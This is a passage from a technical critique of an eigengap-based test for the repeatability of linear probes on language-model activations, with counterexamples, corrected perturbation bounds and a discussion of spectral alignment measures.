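$$\sin\Theta(\hat U, U) \le \frac{\Delta}{\text{gap}(\Gamma)}.$$

Huang attributes this inequality to the Davis–Kahan theorem, named after the mathematicians who announced their results on the subject in 1969 (Davis and Kahan, *Some new bounds on perturbation of subspaces*). As stated, however, the inequality is false. Take

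$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference has eigenvalues −0.6 and 0.6, so $\Delta = 0.6$, which is well below the gap of 1. But the top direction of $\Gamma$ is horizontal and that of $\hat\Gamma$ is vertical. The angle is 90 degrees and its sine is 1, not 0.6 or less. (No sample could produce exactly this pair, because here the second coordinate is always zero in the population. Adding 0.1 to every diagonal entry removes that objection and changes neither the error nor the gap.)

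The mistake lies in the denominator. For the top $k$ directions, the classical theorem divides by $\lambda_k - \hat\lambda_{k+1}$, the distance from a true eigenvalue to an estimated one. In the example this is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, which gives the correct limit of 1. To get back to the true gap one can use Weyl's inequality, by which no eigenvalue moves by more than $\Delta$. The denominator is then at least $\text{gap} - \Delta$, so that

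$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\Delta}{\text{gap} - \Delta} \qquad \text{if } \Delta < \text{gap}.$$

The right-hand side is below 1 only if $\Delta$ is less than half the gap.

Huang's reference list includes a paper on this problem, *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* by Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014). They proved a version of the theorem that uses only the true gap, with an extra factor of 2 in the bound. For a single direction, it is $\sin\Theta \le 2\Delta/\text{gap}$. They also reported that some published work had used the true gap without justification. To show that the factor of 2 is necessary, they constructed an example much like the one above, in which an error barely larger than half the gap turns the subspace by 90 degrees.

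Below half the gap, a sharper limit is available. Seelmann (2013), in *On an estimate in the subspace perturbation problem*, explains why half the gap is the natural threshold: beyond it, the two groups of eigenvalues may run together, and there may no longer be a separate top group to estimate. When one group lies entirely above the other, as the top $k$ eigenvalues do, the best possible limit is

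$$\Theta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{2\Delta}{\text{gap}}\right) \qquad \text{for } \Delta < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gap}.$$

A companion paper, Seelmann's *Notes on the sin 2Θ theorem* (2013), gives a pair of two-by-two matrices that reach this limit exactly. The table compares the three limits for a single direction.

| Error divided by gap | Limit on the angle according to Huang | Best possible limit | Limit from Yu and colleagues |
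|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.7° | 5.8° | 11.5° |
| 0.25 | 14.5° | 15.0° | 30.0° |
| 0.40 | 23.6° | 26.6° | 53.1° |
| 0.49 | 29.3° | 39.3° | 78.5° |
| 0.60 | 36.9° | 90° | 90° |

Huang's inequality is almost right at small ratios. Random errors also seldom take the worst possible form, which may be why none of the points in Huang's synthetic experiments violated it.

A threshold of half the gap guarantees an angle below 45 degrees, which rules out a swap of directions but still allows a large rotation. To keep the angle below 10 degrees, the ratio has to be below $\tfrac12 \sin 20°$, or about 0.17.

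The mistake can mislead an auditor even though the auditor uses the gap of $\hat\Gamma$ and not the unknown gap of $\Gamma$. In the counterexample, the test would correctly fail, because the error of 0.6 exceeds the sample's gap of 0.2. But if the two matrices are swapped, so that the truth is diag(0.4, 0.6) and the estimate is diag(1, 0), the sample's gap is 1 and the error is still 0.6. The test then passes although the estimated direction is off by 90 degrees. The corrected rule still holds after the swap because the limit on the angle is symmetric in the two matrices, so an auditor can safely compare the error with half the sample's gap.

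### From the angle to the probe's answers

The proof next turns the angle into a limit on how far a probe's score can move. For any activation $h$,

$$\left|a^\top \hat U^\top h - a^\top U^\top h\right| \le (1 + \sqrt{2})\,\lVert h \rVert \,\sin\Theta.$$

A long activation vector can move further than a short one, so Huang assumes that no activation is longer than some bound $B$, clipping activations if necessary.

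The inequality also assumes that the columns of $\hat U$ and $U$ match. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so software may return $(1, 0)$ on one sample and $(-1, 0)$ on the next. Both vectors span the same line, so the angle between the subspaces is zero, but with fixed weights $a$ the sign change reverses every probe output. Huang's formal statement assumes aligned eigenvectors, which nobody can check without knowing $U$.

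Anyone using the method would avoid this problem by training new weights on the sample's own coordinates. Estimating those weights from a finite number of labelled examples, rather than the whole population, adds an error that the theorem omits. With a few hundred labels, this could easily be the larger of the two errors. The theorem also doesn't cover the probes that most researchers train, because ordinary logistic regression doesn't project onto a top-$k$ subspace.

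The margin condition then converts the change in score into a probability. Two classifiers can disagree about an example only if the change in score is large enough to carry it across the boundary. The benchmark's score for that example must then have been close to zero, and the margin condition limits how often this happens. The result, with Huang's version of the angle, is

$$\Pr(\hat f \ne f_\star) \le C\left((1+\sqrt{2})\,B\,\frac{\Delta}{\text{gap}}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

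With $C$, $B$ and $\kappa$ equal to 1, the bound is 0.24 at a ratio of 0.1. At a ratio of 0.5 it is 1.21, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Other constants don't help at the higher ratio. No score can exceed $B$ in size, so setting $t = B$ in the margin condition makes its left side 1, and $CB^\kappa$ must be at least 1. The bound is therefore at least 1, and so empty, for every ratio above $1/(1+\sqrt2) = 0.41$, whatever the data. In realistic cases it is likely to be empty at much lower ratios. If the scores are roughly normal around the boundary, with a standard deviation of a tenth of $B$, then $CB$ is about 8, and the bound drops below 1 only when the ratio is below about 0.05. Passing the test therefore gives no guarantee about the probe's answers, even with the corrected threshold of half the gap.

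Huang calls the left-hand side "misclassification risk", but the label $Y$ does not appear in it. It is the probability that the estimated probe disagrees with the best classifier inside the subspace. The probe's error on the label depends on that classifier's own error too:

$$\Pr(\hat f \ne Y) \le \Pr(f_\star \ne Y) + \Pr(\hat f \ne f_\star).$$

The theorem bounds only the last term. In the two-cloud example, the second term is small for a top direction estimated from a large sample, so repeated samples would yield nearly the same probe. But a probe that uses only that direction gets only about 53% of statements right, even with the best threshold, because the direction is nearly horizontal and truth varies vertically.

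### How many examples the theorem requires

The remaining step estimates $\Delta$ from the sample size. Averages of random matrices settle down much as averages of random numbers do, and *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) presents the matrix Bernstein inequality in those terms, as an extension of a classical inequality for sums of bounded random variables. Huang takes the inequality from Tropp's *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010). With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

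$$\Delta \le \sqrt{\frac{2v \log(2d/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2R\log(2d/\delta)}{3n}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $R$ bounds how far $hh^\top$ can be from $\Gamma$ for any single activation $h$, and $v = \lVert \mathbb{E}[(hh^\top - \Gamma)^2] \rVert_{\text{op}}$ measures how much $hh^\top$ varies on average.

The second term shrinks faster, so from some sample size on it is smaller than the first, and $\Delta$ is at most twice the first term. Huang then requires that this be no more than half the gap. Solving for $n$ gives

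$$n \ge \frac{32\,v}{\text{gap}^2}\,\log\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

For $d = 768$, the width of the smaller BERT model, with $v = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is 10.3. A gap of 0.1 then requires about 9,900 examples, and a gap of 0.01 requires about 990,000. The number of coordinates matters much less. With 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and the same $v$, a gap of 0.1 would require about 11,500 examples.

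None of the 9,900 examples needs a label, so the requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, at least for a developer with plenty of text from the right source. The formula also overestimates the number needed. For $R = 2$, applying the Bernstein inequality directly, without first doubling the larger term, reduces it to about 3,000. The inequality itself can also be loose. Tropp shows that when all the matrices act within a smaller subspace, the dimension of that subspace can replace $d$, and even then the logarithm is sometimes unnecessary. *Precise sample covariance spectral norm error* (2026) aims to give the exact size of the error for a given sample size instead of an upper bound, which would matter most when data are expensive.

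However, the number of examples the formula gives is only enough for a ratio of 0.5. At that ratio, the top direction may still turn by up to 45 degrees, and the bound doesn't rule out any level of disagreement. Since the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, a ratio of 0.1 requires 25 times as many examples, or about 250,000 for a gap of 0.1.

The sample-size formula oddly uses a stricter threshold (half the gap) than the pass rule does (the whole gap). Huang uses half the gap to simplify the algebra, not to correct the angle, but it happens to be the right threshold.

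### The procedure

Huang gives a recipe for applying the test to a frozen network. Its inputs are a dataset, a layer and a choice of $k$.

1. Run the dataset through the network with dropout off and batch normalisation frozen, and record the activations. Check for heavy tails, meaning a kurtosis far above 3 (the value for a normal distribution) or a tail index below 4.
2. If the tails are heavy, clip the activations, or replace extreme values with the nearest acceptable ones.
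3. Compute $\hat\Gamma$, and find its leading eigenvalues with a randomised singular value decomposition, a fast approximate method.
4. Compute the gap, $\hat\lambda_k - \hat\lambda_{k+1}$. If it is small, collect more data or change $k$, and perhaps add mild ridge regularisation.
5. Split the data into two halves, A and B, by stratified sampling. Estimate the error as $\hat\Delta = \frac12 \lVert \hat\Gamma_A - \hat\Gamma_B \rVert_{\text{op}}$, and check that it shrinks as the sample grows.
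6. Pass the probe if $\hat\Delta$ is smaller than the gap, and fail it otherwise.
7. For heavy-tailed data, try clipping at each quantile from 0.80 to 0.98 and keep the one with the lowest ratio of error to gap.
8. Estimate the sample size needed to bring the ratio down to about 0.5, from the formula $n_{\min} \approx C \log d / \text{gap}^2$.
9. Report the spectrum, the ratio, the verdict, the clipping quantile, $n_{\min}$ and the probe's accuracy.

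Some of this advice needs correcting. Ridge regularisation normally adds a constant $\rho$ to every diagonal entry of the matrix. That raises every eigenvalue by $\rho$, so it changes neither the gap nor the eigenvectors. Huang's explanation of the fourth step describes the gap as the difference between the top two eigenvalues, which is true only for $k = 1$. Changing $k$ until the gap looks large enough is also risky, because it selects a subspace for its stability, and that subspace may not contain the property the auditor cares about. The search over clipping quantiles has a similar drawback. It favours whichever version of the data comes closest to passing, and the verdict then applies only to activations clipped that way.

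The estimate in the fifth step is clever, since $\Gamma$ itself is unknown and nobody can compute $\Delta$ directly. Write $E_A$ and $E_B$ for the errors of the two half-sample matrices. The full-sample matrix is the average of the two, so its error is

$$\hat\Gamma - \Gamma = \tfrac12 (E_A + E_B), \qquad \text{while} \qquad \tfrac12(\hat\Gamma_A - \hat\Gamma_B) = \tfrac12(E_A - E_B).$$

The unknown $\Gamma$ cancels in the second expression. The two errors are independent and average zero, so changing the sign of one does not change the variance of their sum. For a single entry whose full-sample variance is $\sigma^2/n$, each half has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$, their difference has $4\sigma^2/n$, and half the difference has $\sigma^2/n$, the same as the full sample. In large samples the errors are also roughly symmetric around zero, so $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta$ have nearly the same distribution.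 Tropp uses a related trick, symmetrisation, to prove some of his inequalities.

However, $\hat\Delta$ behaves like a second, nearly independent draw from the same distribution as the true error. The true error will therefore exceed it about half the time, so $\hat\Delta$ is not an upper limit. An auditor who splits the data once and finds a ratio just under the threshold has learned little. Repeating the random split many times and taking a high percentile of the results would improve the test with little extra computation.

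The bootstrap is an established alternative. The auditor draws $n$ activations from the sample with replacement, computes their second-moment matrix, and records its operator-norm distance from $\hat\Gamma$. Several hundred repetitions approximate the distribution of $\Delta$, and its 95th percentile can replace $\hat\Delta$ in the test. Lopes, Erichson and Mahoney (2019), in *Bootstrapping the Operator Norm in High Dimensions*, proved that this works for centred data without very heavy tails, provided that the $j$-th eigenvalue falls faster than $1/j$. The guaranteed rate at which the approximation improves does not depend on the number of coordinates, but it is slow. If the eigenvalues fall as $1/j^2$, the rate is only $n^{-0.05}$, up to logarithmic factors. The method also performed well in their simulations when eigenvalues were repeated. This matters here because the gap is small when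 eigenvalues nearly coincide, and such eigenvalues are known to cause difficulty when bootstrapping the eigenvalues themselves.

With an error estimate of this kind, the auditor can replace the sixth step with the corrected rule, which requires the error to be below half the gap, or below 0.17 times the gap if the angle must be at most 10 degrees. As Huang acknowledges, failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because the error may affect only directions that the probe does not use.

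The eighth step also has a simpler form that avoids the unknown constant $C$. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, reaching a target ratio $r$ takes about $n\,(\hat\Delta / (r \cdot \text{gap}))^2$ examples. A sample of 1,000 activations with a ratio of 0.8 would pass Huang's rule, but under the corrected rule the auditor would need about 2,600 activations to reach a ratio of 0.5, and about 22,000 to reach 0.17.

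## What the eigengap test shows and what it cannot see

Huang tested the rule on simulated activations drawn from mixtures of Gaussian distributions or mixtures of Student-t distributions, which are also bell-shaped but produce many more extreme values. The samples contained between 100 and 1,000 points, and each experiment ran with 100 random seeds. Huang chose the true matrix $\Gamma$ for each simulation and could therefore calculate the estimation error $\Delta$ exactly.

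### The simulations

The main finding is that below about 500 samples, the error approached the eigengap and the probe's error rate rose sharply. Huang concludes that the theoretical and observed boundaries coincide. But the theorem already puts no meaningful limit on disagreement when the error equals the gap, so it doesn't predict a sharp rise there.

The figure of 500 can't be applied to other data either, because the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Halving the gap would presumably move the transition to about 2,000 examples, and doubling the gap would move it to about 125. Huang does not report the size of the gap, the number of coordinates or $k$.

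Clipping extreme values made almost no difference to the Gaussian data. With the Student-t data, Huang tried quantiles from 0.40 to 0.995 and found that the estimated subspace was closest to the true one at 0.51 to 0.53, which is severe clipping that alters nearly half of the values. The optimum stayed in this range for different sample sizes and for heavier and lighter tails. Yet Huang's guide for real networks covers only quantiles from 0.80 to 0.98, which excludes the optimum from the simulations. The two procedures may not even clip the same thing, because Huang describes truncating the probe's outputs in the experiments but clipping the activations in the guide.

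On the Student-t data, error also did not scale with sample size as predicted. When activations are heavy-tailed, four times as much data may therefore not halve the error.

Huang knew $\Delta$ exactly in the simulations, so they did not test the estimate from two half-samples that an auditor would have to use. Huang also did not test the rule on a real network or compare it with other diagnostics, although Huang writes that it can be applied directly to models such as BERT and ResNet. Searches by title, author and topic in December 2026 found no later paper that tests or cites the rule.

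Some evidence about eigengaps in real networks comes from work on a different problem. *The Matching Principle* (2026) studies training penalties meant to prepare a network for changed conditions. Before applying a penalty to the top $r$ directions of an estimated matrix, it checks the ratio $\lambda_r / \lambda_{r+1}$. On Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects, the ratio was about 1.00, so the matrix had no distinct top subspace, and the method failed as predicted. On the other datasets, a small gap was a reason for distrust, but the size of the gap did not predict how much the penalty would help. The one correct warning is encouraging, but it concerns neither probes nor Huang's comparison of the gap with sampling error.

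### Shuffled labels

Suppose an auditor takes 200 statements from the example of the two flat clouds and shuffles their labels at random. The activations do not change, so neither do $\hat\Gamma$ and its eigengap. The error is still about a tenth of the gap, so the test still passes, but the best probe's accuracy falls from 84% to 50%.

A probe trained on random labels is also not repeatable, because it points in a different direction each time someone draws a new sample and shuffles its labels. Yet it passes the test, so the test is wrong even about repeatability, the one property it is meant to predict. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which keeps the weights within the subspace fixed and lets only the subspace move. But it is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that the matrix encodes how the activations align with the label.

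Labels could affect one step of the procedure, the split into halves. Huang recommends a stratified split, which normally means that both halves contain the same share of each class. Shuffling the labels would then change the split slightly, and $\hat\Delta$ with it. That could change a borderline verdict, but so could any other random split.

The definition in the appendix to Huang's paper, based on derivatives of a log-probability, might seem to bring the label back:

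$$s(x, z) = \nabla_z \log p(x \mid z), \qquad \Gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[s\, s^\top\right].$$

Such a matrix depends on how the distribution of $x$ changes with $z$. If $z$ were closely related to the property of interest, the top directions might be relevant to that property. However, $z$ must be continuous for the derivative to exist, so it cannot be a true-or-false label. A frozen language model also does not come with a formula for $p(x \mid z)$, and Huang's guide for real networks uses plain activations instead.

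A version with labels is possible. The gradient of a logistic probe's loss on one example is $(p - y)\,h$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to "true", so the corresponding matrix is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - p)^2\, h h^\top\right].$$

Before training, all weights are zero, so $p$ is one half for every example. The factor $(y-p)^2$ is then one quarter for either label, and the matrix is $\Gamma/4$. This may be the best justification for calling $\Gamma$ a Fisher matrix, but it also means that the matrix does not depend on the labels. The labels affect it only once the probe has been trained and $p$ differs between examples, and by then the auditor can evaluate the probe itself.

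### Large variance without signal

In the two-cloud example, the test passes for a direction that is almost useless for telling true from false. The same can happen in real models, because their directions of greatest variance need not carry the property of interest.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a counterexample. They trained probes to predict people's year of birth from Llama-2-7B's activations at the last token of the name. They used ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and chose the penalty that gave the best direction for changing the model's answers. The activations had a variance of 3.83 along that direction and 25,570, about 6,700 times as much, along the top principal component, which the probe largely ignored. A test with $k = 1$ would measure how well a sample can locate this top component, which hardly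 matters for predicting the year of birth.

Raising $k$ until the subspace includes the useful direction does not solve the problem. A direction's variance is the average of the variances of the principal components that make it up, weighted by their squared shares. With an average of 3.83, no more than half of the squared weight can lie on components with variances above 7.7. To capture more than half of the direction, $k$ therefore has to reach components below 7.7, and the eigengap there cannot exceed 7.7 either. The sampling error, meanwhile, includes the error in the largest variance. For 8,000 roughly Gaussian activations, the number of prompts in the experiment, this is typically about

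$$25{,}570 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{8{,}000}} \approx 400.$$

The ratio of error to gap is then above 50, and the test fails. Reducing the ratio to one half would take about 90 million prompts. Most of this error is harmless, because misestimating the top variance doesn't rotate any of the directions, but the operator norm still counts it in full. With a spectrum this steep, whether the test passes depends mostly on the auditor's choice of $k$.

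In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) define another label-free index. It measures how concentrated the spectrum of the activations is, and they prove a link between it and class separation. But to predict how well probes for social bias would perform in six open-weight language models, they measured class separation directly, which requires labels.

### Whitening and rescaling

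The test can also fail when nothing is wrong with the probe. Whitening is a common preprocessing step that subtracts the mean and rescales the activations so that the variance is 1 in every direction. In the two-cloud example the new coordinates are

$$x_1 = \frac{h_1 - 3}{3}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{h_2 - 1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The whitened activations have the identity as their second-moment matrix, so both eigenvalues are 1 and the gap falls from 16.2 to 0. If the auditor whitens with the sample's own mean and covariance, the sample's gap is also exactly zero. The two halves still differ slightly, so $\hat\Delta$ is positive and the test fails however much data the auditor collects.

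Rewritten in the new coordinates, the probe gives every statement the same score as before, so its accuracy remains 84%. Its score was $2h_2 - 2$, which becomes $2\sqrt{2}\,x_2$. For example, the statement at $(5, 2.5)$ moves to about $(0.67, 1.06)$ and still scores 3. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) describes the general rule. If an invertible affine map $g$ (a linear map plus a constant shift) changes the coordinates, the probe $f$ has a counterpart $f \circ g^{-1}$ that gives each input the same score as before.

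Rescaling can also produce a pass. Multiplying $h_2$ by 10 and leaving $h_1$ alone doesn't change the information in the activations, but it makes the gap about 288 and moves the top direction to within 6 degrees of the vertical. The test passes again, now for a direction that separates true statements from false ones quite well.

Lee and Kondor prove that, under some technical conditions, two models that produce the same output scores for every input have final-layer activations related by an invertible affine map. The map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the eigengap test might pass one model and fail the other, even though any linear probe for one has an exact equivalent for the other.

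The whitening argument strictly applies only to probes trained without a penalty, and only when the data uniquely determine the weights. When many probes fit the training data perfectly, the one that training selects depends on how the activations are scaled, so the spectrum can matter.

### A gap that comes from the mean

Because Huang's matrix is uncentred, part of it reflects only where the cloud of activations lies. With $\mu$ as the mean activation and $\Sigma$ as the covariance,

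$$\Gamma = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top.$$

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) uses the sample version of this identity to explain why centred and uncentred measures of a spectrum differ. The extra term's only nonzero eigenvalue is the squared length of the mean, so a mean far from zero can create an eigengap by itself.

Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent, each has mean zero and variance 2, and only $h_2$ carries information about truth. Then $\Gamma$ has two equal eigenvalues, so there is no gap and the test fails. Adding 10 to $h_1$ for every statement changes the eigenvalues to 102 and 2. With 200 statements, the sampling error is about 2, a fiftieth of the gap, so the test passes.

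The shift doesn't affect an ordinary probe, because the probe's constant term absorbs it. Huang's classifier has no constant term. With $k = 1$, its only input is the horizontal coordinate, which is always close to 10, so it gives the same answer for practically every statement. Its answers are therefore extremely repeatable, as the theorem implies, but no more accurate than guessing.

Means of this kind occur in real networks. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined activations from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In a late layer, the largest singular value dominated the spectrum, and its direction had a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 with the mean activation. The mean generally grew stronger during training. For activations like these, an auditor could conclude little more from a pass at $k = 1$ than that the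 sample gives a good estimate of the mean.

A single unusual token can have the same effect if the auditor pools activations from all positions in the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one singular value dominates when the first token's activation vector is far longer than the rest. Suppose that one token in every hundred is a first token, with an activation of length 1,000 that always points in the same direction, and that the other activations have length 10. The long activations contribute 10,000 to the mean square along their direction, while the others contribute 99 in total across all directions. The gap is at least 9,900, and it separates the first token from everything else.

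Excluding that token and subtracting the mean would remove both problems. Poulis and colleagues, for example, subtracted the training set's mean before fitting their probes. A test of such probes should use the same centred activations. But centring does not help with shuffled labels or with a large variance unrelated to the label.

### A change of source

Both half-samples in the test come from the source data. As the sample grows, the difference between them shrinks towards zero, so any representation with a gap between $\lambda_k$ and $\lambda_{k+1}$ will eventually pass. The test does not use the target data, and collecting more source data makes a pass more likely without making transfer more likely.

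To explain why early-layer probes ranked negated statements about cities backwards, Poulis and colleagues compared two directions. One separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not the sentence contains "not", while the other reverses when the sentence is negated. At layer 7 the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, and the stable one about 0.1. By the middle layers the stable direction explained more. Both directions separate true from false in a sample of statements without negation, so neither examining that sample nor splitting it in half and comparing the halves can reveal that one of them will reverse.

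An auditor with unlabelled target data could extend the test by comparing the source matrix with the target matrix. In the earlier example where every point moves up by 2, the operator norm of the difference is about 11. This is well above a sampling error of 1 to 2, so the comparison would reveal the shift. Like any method without target labels, the comparison would still miss a case where the true and false statements swap positions.

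Huang also suggests tracking the ratio of error to gap across layers or across checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training), as an early warning of instability. A low ratio at two checkpoints means each has a well-defined top subspace, but the two subspaces may differ. If $\Gamma$ is diag(10, 1) at one checkpoint and diag(1, 10) at the next, the gap is 9 both times, although the top direction has turned by 90 degrees. Detecting this change requires measuring the angle between the subspaces or running the old probe on the new activations.

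### Huang's replies and the probes that suit the test

Huang describes the condition as sufficient but not necessary, which is a fair answer to the whitening example, where the test fails but the probe is fine. That description does not address the cases where the test passes although even the best classifier in the chosen subspace is poor.

Huang also presents the test as a complement to other methods, an easily computed signal of when further evaluation is worthwhile. A screening test can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, but it should at least tend to give worse probes worse verdicts. No experiment has yet examined whether this one does. If one direction dominates the spectrum, almost any probe will pass at $k = 1$ and fail at a large $k$.

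The test is most informative for probes that use only the top principal components. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) trained such probes on the first 64 components of each activation. This restriction had a negligible effect on AUROC for a probe based on the difference between the class means. The paper then used 64 components for logistic and other linear probes too, and reports that this made training more stable with little loss of performance. Anyone who wants to reuse such a probe, or to claim that the property lies in those 64 dimensions, needs to know whether a new sample would give the same subspace. A pass at $k = 64$, together with good held-out accuracy inside the subspace, would be evidence that the result is repeatable. A fail would be less informative, since it might mean only that the 64th and 65th components are hard to tell apart, and perhaps neither contributes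 much to the probe.

Regularised probes are an intermediate case. Emneby and colleagues give the weight that ridge regression assigns to each principal component, for centred data and a numerical target:

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the component's covariance with the target, $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty (not an eigenvalue). Without a penalty the denominator is $\sigma_i^2$, so a chance covariance with the target can give a component with very little variance a very large weight. In the birth-year experiment $\lambda$ was 10,000 and $n$ was 8,000, so $\lambda/n$ was 1.25. A component with a variance of 1.25 kept half of its unpenalised weight, and one with a variance of 0.02 kept less than 2%.

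If the variances drop abruptly, say from 100 to 0.01, a penalty between those values has nearly the same effect as discarding the lower components, so the eigengap there is relevant. If the variances decline gradually, the penalty affects neighbouring components almost equally, so exchanging two of them hardly changes the probe and a small gap does no harm. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances $c_i$, so even under a strong penalty, a component with a huge variance gets no weight if it is uncorrelated with the target.

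The penalty can also affect repeatability more than anything in the spectrum does. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the birth-year data, the unpenalised probe's mean squared error was 0.05 on the training examples and 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. Both probes used the same activations, so the eigengap test would have given the same result for both at any given $k$.

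## Spectral scores that predict how well a new probe will do

Ridge regression gives a component a large weight only if the component varies together with the target. The spectrum alone cannot show whether it does, so forecasting how well a new probe will do also requires labels. A theory called task–model alignment uses both the spectrum and the labels to forecast how good a probe the activations will support and how many labelled examples that probe will need.

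### Splitting the label among the eigenvectors

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, developed the theory for kernel regression, a family of methods that includes ridge regression on frozen activations. For a linear probe, the relevant directions are the eigenvectors of $\Gamma$, the same second-moment matrix that the eigengap test uses. Write $v_\rho$ for the $\rho$-th eigenvector and $\eta_\rho$ for its eigenvalue. The best linear probe that unlimited data could produce is then

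$$\bar f(h) = \sum_\rho \bar w_\rho\,(v_\rho \cdot h),$$

where $\bar w_\rho$ is its weight on the $\rho$-th direction. Since $v_\rho \cdot h$ has a mean square of $\eta_\rho$, this direction contributes $\eta_\rho \bar w_\rho^2$ to the mean square of $\bar f$. Canatar and colleagues call this contribution power, and they define the cumulative power of the top $k$ directions as

$$C(k) = \frac{\sum_{\rho \le k} \eta_\rho \bar w_\rho^2}{\sum_{\rho} \eta_\rho \bar w_\rho^2}.$$

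If $C(k)$ rises towards 1 within the first few directions, the label depends on directions of high variance, and a probe can learn it from few examples. In the example of the two flat clouds, after subtracting the mean, $C(1)$ is 0 and $C(2)$ is 1. The top direction therefore has the lowest possible cumulative power, even though it passes the eigengap test.

Canatar and colleagues used the same kernel to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and, in a separate task, 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, so a score based on the spectrum alone would have been about the same for both. But cumulative power rose faster for 0s and 1s, and the error on that task also fell faster as the number of training examples grew.

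Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, use a closely related measure. Put the $n$ activations in the rows of a matrix with singular values $s_i$. Each left singular vector $u_i$ lists the examples' coordinates along the $i$-th direction, rescaled so that the list has length 1. With $y$ as the vector of labels, coded as 1 and −1, the alignment at a threshold $\tau$ is

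$$\text{Alignment}(\tau) = \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge \tau} (u_i \cdot y)^2.$$

Alignment is good if this sum stays large as $\tau$ rises. On 10,000 images of two digits, the top few singular vectors accounted for most of the label. When Imani and colleagues shuffled the labels, the sum was spread roughly evenly over all directions. This suggests a baseline of $k/n$, the approximate share of their power that random labels put in the top $k$ directions. For 1,000 statements, that is 1% in the top 10. Shuffled labels therefore score badly on alignment but pass the eigengap test.

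An auditor should compute alignment on examples from outside the network's training data, because alignment on the training examples can result from memorisation. Imani and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs, and its last hidden layer became strongly aligned with those labels.

### A wide and a narrow direction

Two labellings can be equally separable and still differ in how hard they are to learn. Imani and colleagues illustrate this with points on a circle of radius 1, half clustered around 45 degrees and half around the opposite point. The points spread widely along the diagonal through the clusters (singular value 9.58) and narrowly across it (2.84). (The paper gives 1,000 points, but the squared singular values of unit-length points must add up to the number of points, and these add up to about 100.) One labelling makes each cluster a class, and the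 other divides the points into those above the diagonal and those below it. A straight line separates the classes perfectly in both cases.

Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ multiplies the unpenalised weight on each direction by $s_i^2/(s_i^2 + \lambda)$. For $\lambda = 10$ the two factors are

$$\frac{91.8}{101.8} = 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8.1}{18.1} = 0.45.$$

The probe keeps 90% of the signal in the wide direction but only 45% in the narrow one.

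This loss does not necessarily cause mistakes. If the label depends only on the narrow direction, the probe's scores are less than half as large as they should be, but they have the right sign. Uneven shrinkage does more damage when the label depends on both directions. If the ideal probe weights them equally, the ridge probe's weights are in the ratio 0.90 to 0.45, which turns it about 19 degrees towards the wide direction.

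### The learning curve

Canatar and colleagues derived a formula for the expected error of such a probe after training on $P$ examples. On average, the trained probe recovers a fraction $r_\rho$ of each ideal weight $\bar w_\rho$, and this fraction depends on an effective penalty $\kappa$:

$$r_\rho = \frac{P\eta_\rho}{P\eta_\rho + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \lambda + \frac{\kappa}{P} \sum_\rho r_\rho.$$

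Here $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. Since $\kappa$ appears on both sides of its own equation, one has to solve for it numerically, and it is never smaller than $\lambda$. The expected error $E_g$ is the mean squared difference between the trained probe's score and $\bar f$, averaged over possible training sets:

$$E_g = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_\rho \left[(1 - r_\rho)^2\, \eta_\rho \bar w_\rho^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 r_\rho^2}{P}\right], \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{P} \sum_\rho r_\rho^2.$$

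The first term in the brackets comes from the signal the probe fails to recover, and the second from the label noise it fits. The variance of that noise is $\sigma^2$, which in practice includes any part of the label that no linear probe can express. The factor with $\gamma$ increases the error to account for variation between training sets.

The fraction $r_\rho$ is the ridge factor from the circle example, with $P\eta_\rho$ in place of $s_i^2$ and $\kappa$ in place of $\lambda$. For the 100 points on the circle, $\kappa$ is 10.14, so the two calculations nearly agree. The table applies the formula to the same two directions for different numbers of examples. It uses $\lambda = 10$ and a label that is an exact linear function of the activations, and it gives errors as shares of the label's power.

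| Training examples | Error if the label follows the wide direction | Error if the label follows the narrow direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 88% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1.2% |

For the same error, the narrow label needs about 11 times as many examples, which is the ratio of the two eigenvalues.

The spectrum does not matter if there is no penalty and there are more examples than directions. Then $\kappa$ is zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma^2 N/(P - N)$ for $N$ directions, which contains no eigenvalues. This agrees with the whitening example. With fewer examples than directions, $\kappa$ stays above zero even without a penalty, so the spectrum matters.

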